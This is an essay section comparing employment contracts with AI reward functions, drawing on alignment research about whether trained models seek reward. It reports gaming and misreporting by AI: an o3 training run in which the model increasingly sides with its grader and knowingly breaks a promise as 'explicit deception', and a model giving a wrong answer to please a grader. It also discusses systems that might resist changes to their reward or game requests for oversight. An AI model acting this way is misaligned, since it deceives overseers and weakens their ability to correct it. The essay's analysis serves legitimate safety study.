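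Developers are now using language models to generate training environments. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies that act in them, and the two compete. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a system that generates a database, a set of tools and success criteria for each environment. Generating environments this way makes rare situations much easier to produce, but makes it harder to be sure that the reward is right in them. If a generated criterion wrongly fails good work, the model will appear to have high regret in that environment, and an adversary that selects for high regret may choose it repeatedly.

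## Where the comparison between pay and reward fails

The comparison between contracts and reward functions assumes that a trained system responds to reward as an employee responds to pay. It also makes smaller assumptions, such as that effort is hidden and that payment costs the principal something. Several of these assumptions fail for reward functions. Some of the failures are reasons to make reward depend on results, and others are reasons not to.

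### What a contract leaves unsaid

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield start from the economists' idea of a *complete contingent contract*, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts have many gaps. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The parties can't think of everything, thinking takes time, and a court can't check some of what they care about. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more.

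Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers overlook side effects, stop before they have covered every case, and have goals that no known method can turn into a reward. They also plan to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward function, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

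Law and custom help fill the gaps in people's contracts, but machines lack this help. Suppose a worker earns money for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't cover vases, but she walks around the vase because if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel guilty. These consequences in effect add a term to her contract. A robot trained in an empty room with a reward for each box it moves has no such term and will ignore the vase.

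A general rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed systems that predict how a community would judge an action and count a bad judgement as a loss, much as guilt works in people. Language models trained on human text can now often make this prediction, but it is much less certain that the prediction affects what they do.

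An employer who pays by the box relies on these other penalties to protect her vases. Without them, paying by the box is riskier. This strengthens the case for a reward that ignores the number of boxes, but it equally strengthens the case for one that counts vases as well as boxes, if the designer can think of the vases.

### Does a trained system want its reward?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a human agent already has goals of his own, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal. They argue that the system's goal can still conflict with the designer's, because the system pursues the reward function it was given, which may differ from what the designer wants.

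Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the assumption that a system pursues its reward function. In his view, reward is a signal that changes a system during training, and it need not be the system's goal. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to that action. Training then strengthens processes for dealing with rubbish and bins, because that is what the robot was doing before each press. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

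Turner argues that training systems to get a lot of reward need not make them value it, because training selects equally for anything that always goes with reward, as it did for the agent that ran past the coin. Textbook proofs that learning ends in the policy with the highest reward don't show otherwise, because they assume the learner tries everything. Someone who learned that way would have to travel across the world to take a drug if taking it were rewarding enough. Turner accepts that systems may come to value reward to some degree, but doubts that it will be their main motive.

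In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which still include most reinforcement learning for language models. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Turner that a system that understands its situation well will get more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded for than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour systems that do this. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, answered that a system that came to care about the task early might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

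Lukas Finnveden's reply comes closest to identifying what the disagreement depends on. If pursuing reward differs from doing the task only when a system seizes control of the reward, the system may never learn to pursue reward separately. But if people score its work, the two constantly differ in small ways, and the system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the scorer will like. Training on imperfect tests and graders is clearly the second case. Turner also expected a system to learn about things like rubbish before it had any thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, and said he had not analysed systems that first learn from text. A language model has usually met the idea of reward in text long before it receives any.

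### Measuring the motive

Cheating isn't enough to show that a model seeks reward, because a model that hard-codes the answers to a test may only be repeating a habit that once earned reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model behaves differently when it has different beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

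The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos and research papers, about 20 million tokens for each copy. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy's documents swap the two styles. If only the leadership's wishes determine the model's choice, each copy should use the style its leadership prefers. The documents have to cover both the grader and the leadership because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that everyone else prefers it too. The researchers did not state the preferences in a prompt because models often recognise this as a test.

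They applied the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on, although the rise was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. Its choices between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

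| What the documents describe | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late model already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it trained on the documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out, so unlike the robot with the vase, it had information about the rule it was breaking.

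*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a clearer case. A user asked a late version of the model for an odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of text suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

These results make it hard to argue that reward plays no part in a language model's motives, but they don't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Turner's test is stricter, because his "reward optimizer" would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Højmark and colleagues also tried their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it failed to identify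 the user as the favoured party on three of four tests.

Promising a model something in a prompt seems to have much less effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks whose answers a program could check. Prompts that offered incentives had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), though a test of this size could miss a small one. Giving the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. Successes per unit of cost fell from 0.60 to about 0.21, so the extra resources were poor value unless reliability mattered a great deal.

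Su argues that an incentive has to be something the agent can act on, and so treats resources as an incentive. But a model with more time to think may do better without being more motivated, so this part of the experiment measures ability more than motive. Su also reports that incentives cut cheating from 33 to 12 per cent of cases, but this was in a simulation whose agents were built to respond to incentives. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to rate their own motivation before and after each task, and compares the ratings with their performance, their effort and the tasks they choose.

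### Which results need a motive

Many results about reward functions don't depend on what the system wants. The shaping theorem and the theorem on unhackable proxies are about how reward functions rank policies. The multitask problem can arise whenever training moves behaviour towards what the reward measures.

The contract theorems require agents that respond to payment in environments that are new to the principal. Lagziel and Lehrer's firms, for example, know the odds in every market and buy whatever pays best under the plan. *Two notions of a goal* points out that once a system's training has stopped, it only chooses actions, and reward no longer changes it. Such a system responds to reward in a new environment only if its developer retrains it there or if it has learned to seek reward there by itself.

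Carroll's guarantee depends on the same assumption, because it holds only if the agent never settles for less than he could gain from the known job. The agent in the coin game settled for much less than it could have earned. If a system can do that, a reward equal to a fixed share of output guarantees nothing in a new environment. The argument against bonuses is also weaker, since a system that doesn't seek reward has no reason to switch to a worse asset that the plan would pay more for.

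If the system does seek reward, both theorems apply more directly, and it may find that interfering with the grader is the easiest way to get more. Turner discusses the extreme case of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, and expects it to seize control of its reward unless that reward is something like a constant. Evidence of reward-seeking therefore strengthens the case for outcome-independent reward, but such a reward removes the agent's reason to do anything useful along with its reason to interfere with the grader.

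A constant reward has a different advantage when the system doesn't seek reward. While an indifferent investment firm might buy anything, a language model that gets a constant reward learns nothing from it and keeps behaving much as before, so the developer can test in advance whether that behaviour is good enough.

Agents in contract theory also usually know the odds. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent who is wrong about them, while the principal knows the true transition function. Suppose a job costs the agent 25. He thinks that doing it leads to a certain outcome half the time, and that the outcome never happens if he doesn't do it. The true chance when he does the job is one in ten. A bonus of 50 for that outcome is enough to persuade him, and the principal pays only 5 on average.

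The method starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step, it finds the cheapest payments that make the action the principal wants look best to the agent. In 20 random problems with five states, three actions and three steps, the agent's mistakes about the odds raised the payments the principal promised but lowered the payments she actually made, and she gained overall. A reward designer doesn't gain from such mistakes, because she spends no money on reward. Under distribution shift, she may also be the one who has the odds wrong.

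### Reward that costs nothing

The half commission did badly in the busy town only because it cost the shop owner $450. If commission cost her nothing, she would count all the sales as gains:

| Owner's expected gain if pay is free | Quiet town | Busy town |
|---|---|---|
| Half commission | $800 | $900 |
| Bare salary | $300 | $900 |

The commission is now at least as good as the salary in both towns. The compromise in Carroll's model also disappears, because a designer can set the reward equal to the whole output instead of half. This greatly weakens the case for constant reward when the designer can measure what she wants. Measuring it can still take a lot of time or money if it requires long tests or expert judges.

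A trained system also needs no minimum payment and no persuading to take the job. A salesperson can't pay an enormous fine and wouldn't sign a contract that included one, but a training program can assign any negative reward. In the earlier table of limits on pay, a minimum payment forced pay to be flat when losses had no limit. Without that minimum, the case for constant reward is weaker still.

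It also lets the principal "sell the firm to the agent", which in Carroll's example raised the principal's guarantee from 25 to 75. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for a machine is to reward it for the results of the whole enterprise. A program that labels photographs on a social network could earn reward from the network's size and advertising revenue, and lose some for bad publicity. An offensive label would reduce its reward more than an ordinary mistake would. These measures are still proxies, though, and a single label would hardly change most of them.

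Developers may also want to limit reward to keep a model from moving so far from its original behaviour that it starts to exploit errors in the reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes reward design as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses a reward between 0 and a cap B for each answer. The follower is a language model that maximises reward minus a KL penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The paper compares the cap to limited liability, but the cap's purpose is to prevent this exploitation.

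In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the leader uses these values as rewards, and the penalty has a weight of 1, the share of neutral answers rises only to 23 per cent. With rewards of 0 and 3 it rises to 69 per cent, and the user's average value rises from 1.23 to 1.69. The leader does better by exaggerating the user's preference, and doing so costs her no money.

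Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward capped at B gives B to every answer worth more than the average value the user ends up with, and 0 to every answer worth less. Suppose a model's answers are useless 60 per cent of the time, fair 30 per cent and good 10 per cent, with values of 0, 1 and 2. With B = 1, the leader should reward both fair and good answers, which brings the average value to 0.81. With B = 2, she should reward only the good ones, which brings the average to 1.08, compared with 1.04 if she rewarded the fair ones too.

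They tested a smoother version of this rule by using it to steer two small models as they generated text. This version had the highest average score in all six comparisons. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated its answers at least as good as those of the ordinary methods 67 per cent of the time. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show how often its answers were better.

Among capped rewards, an all-or-nothing reward is about as different from a constant one as possible. But the theorem assumes that the leader knows the user's true values, and the threshold depends on how the original model answers each prompt, so a different model would need a different reward.

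### Inspection and revision

Employers pay for outcomes partly because they can't see effort. A designer can record everything a program does and reward its actions directly, as the school would have done if it could have seen both kinds of teaching hours. So a designer who can tell good actions from bad ones has less reason to use a constant reward.

But judging actions well can be expensive. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study a customer who buys text from a company that might secretly use a cheaper language model than it promised. The customer first makes a cheap check, such as measuring the text's length, and can then pay for a closer inspection. In one example, the better model costs the company 1 and is worth 2 to the customer. The cheap check gives no information, and it costs 1 to do an inspection that reveals which model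 was used. After paying for the model and the inspection, the customer gains nothing.

The customer could inspect only 1 per cent of the time and pay 100 if the company passes. The company's expected payment is still 1, but inspections now cost her only 0.01 on average, so she keeps 0.99. She could always do better by inspecting less often and paying more for a pass, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues restore one either by not letting the customer commit to a probability of inspection or by requiring that inspection never lead to a higher payment than no inspection would. In this example, the second rule takes her profit back to zero.

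They also show that a computer can quickly find the best contract when there are few models to choose from. When the two checks are independent, it can also quickly find the best contract for getting the company to use the most expensive model. In general, though, even finding a roughly good contract is intractable. On question-answering and programming data, contracts with an optional second check did better than those without that flexibility. All of these results concern money paid to a company, so it doesn't matter whether the model has desires. A designer could copy the rare inspections in training, where large rewards cost no money, but a system inspected once in 100 attempts would learn slowly from the inspections.

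A designer can also revise the reward and retrain the system, whereas the investor has to commit to her plan in advance. Because the designer can correct the reward, it doesn't have to be right in every environment, which removes much of the reason for demanding a universal plan. But revision comes too late if the first mistake does lasting damage. It may also fail on a system that seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training might only teach such a system what the grader now rewards.

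Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that a much more capable system might resist changes to its reward, and that the designer might have to compensate it for accepting them, as a party to a contract does when it wants new terms. They suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might show how well aligned it is, because human intervention is worse for a badly aligned system than for a well aligned one. They add that a system could make a simple count of these requests misleading by asking only about harmless decisions.

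### Rivals and unseen results

A program often trains without rivals, but this barely affects the argument, since a cap on pay led to the same flat payment for a single fund manager. The main change is that, without other agents, pay can't depend on another agent's results, so outcome-independent pay has to be constant or random.

A much more important difference is that a designer may never observe the true outcome. The investor at least sees what each firm earned, but a designer may see only a grade, and the grader may have missed an error that nobody will ever find. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe one common source of bad rewards, which is that people tend to reward both what they want and what they believe will lead to it. A shop owner who pays for every call as well as every sale is assuming that calls lead to sales. In the busy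 town that assumption is wrong, and she would be paying her salespeople to make calls when the shop is already full of customers.

Reward, unlike pay, costs the designer nothing, and this difference strengthens the case for outcome-independent reward more than any other. It makes rewarding the wrong thing a worse problem, because an employer who pays for useless calls at least sees the cost in her wage bill, while a designer can make the same mistake a million times without any such warning.
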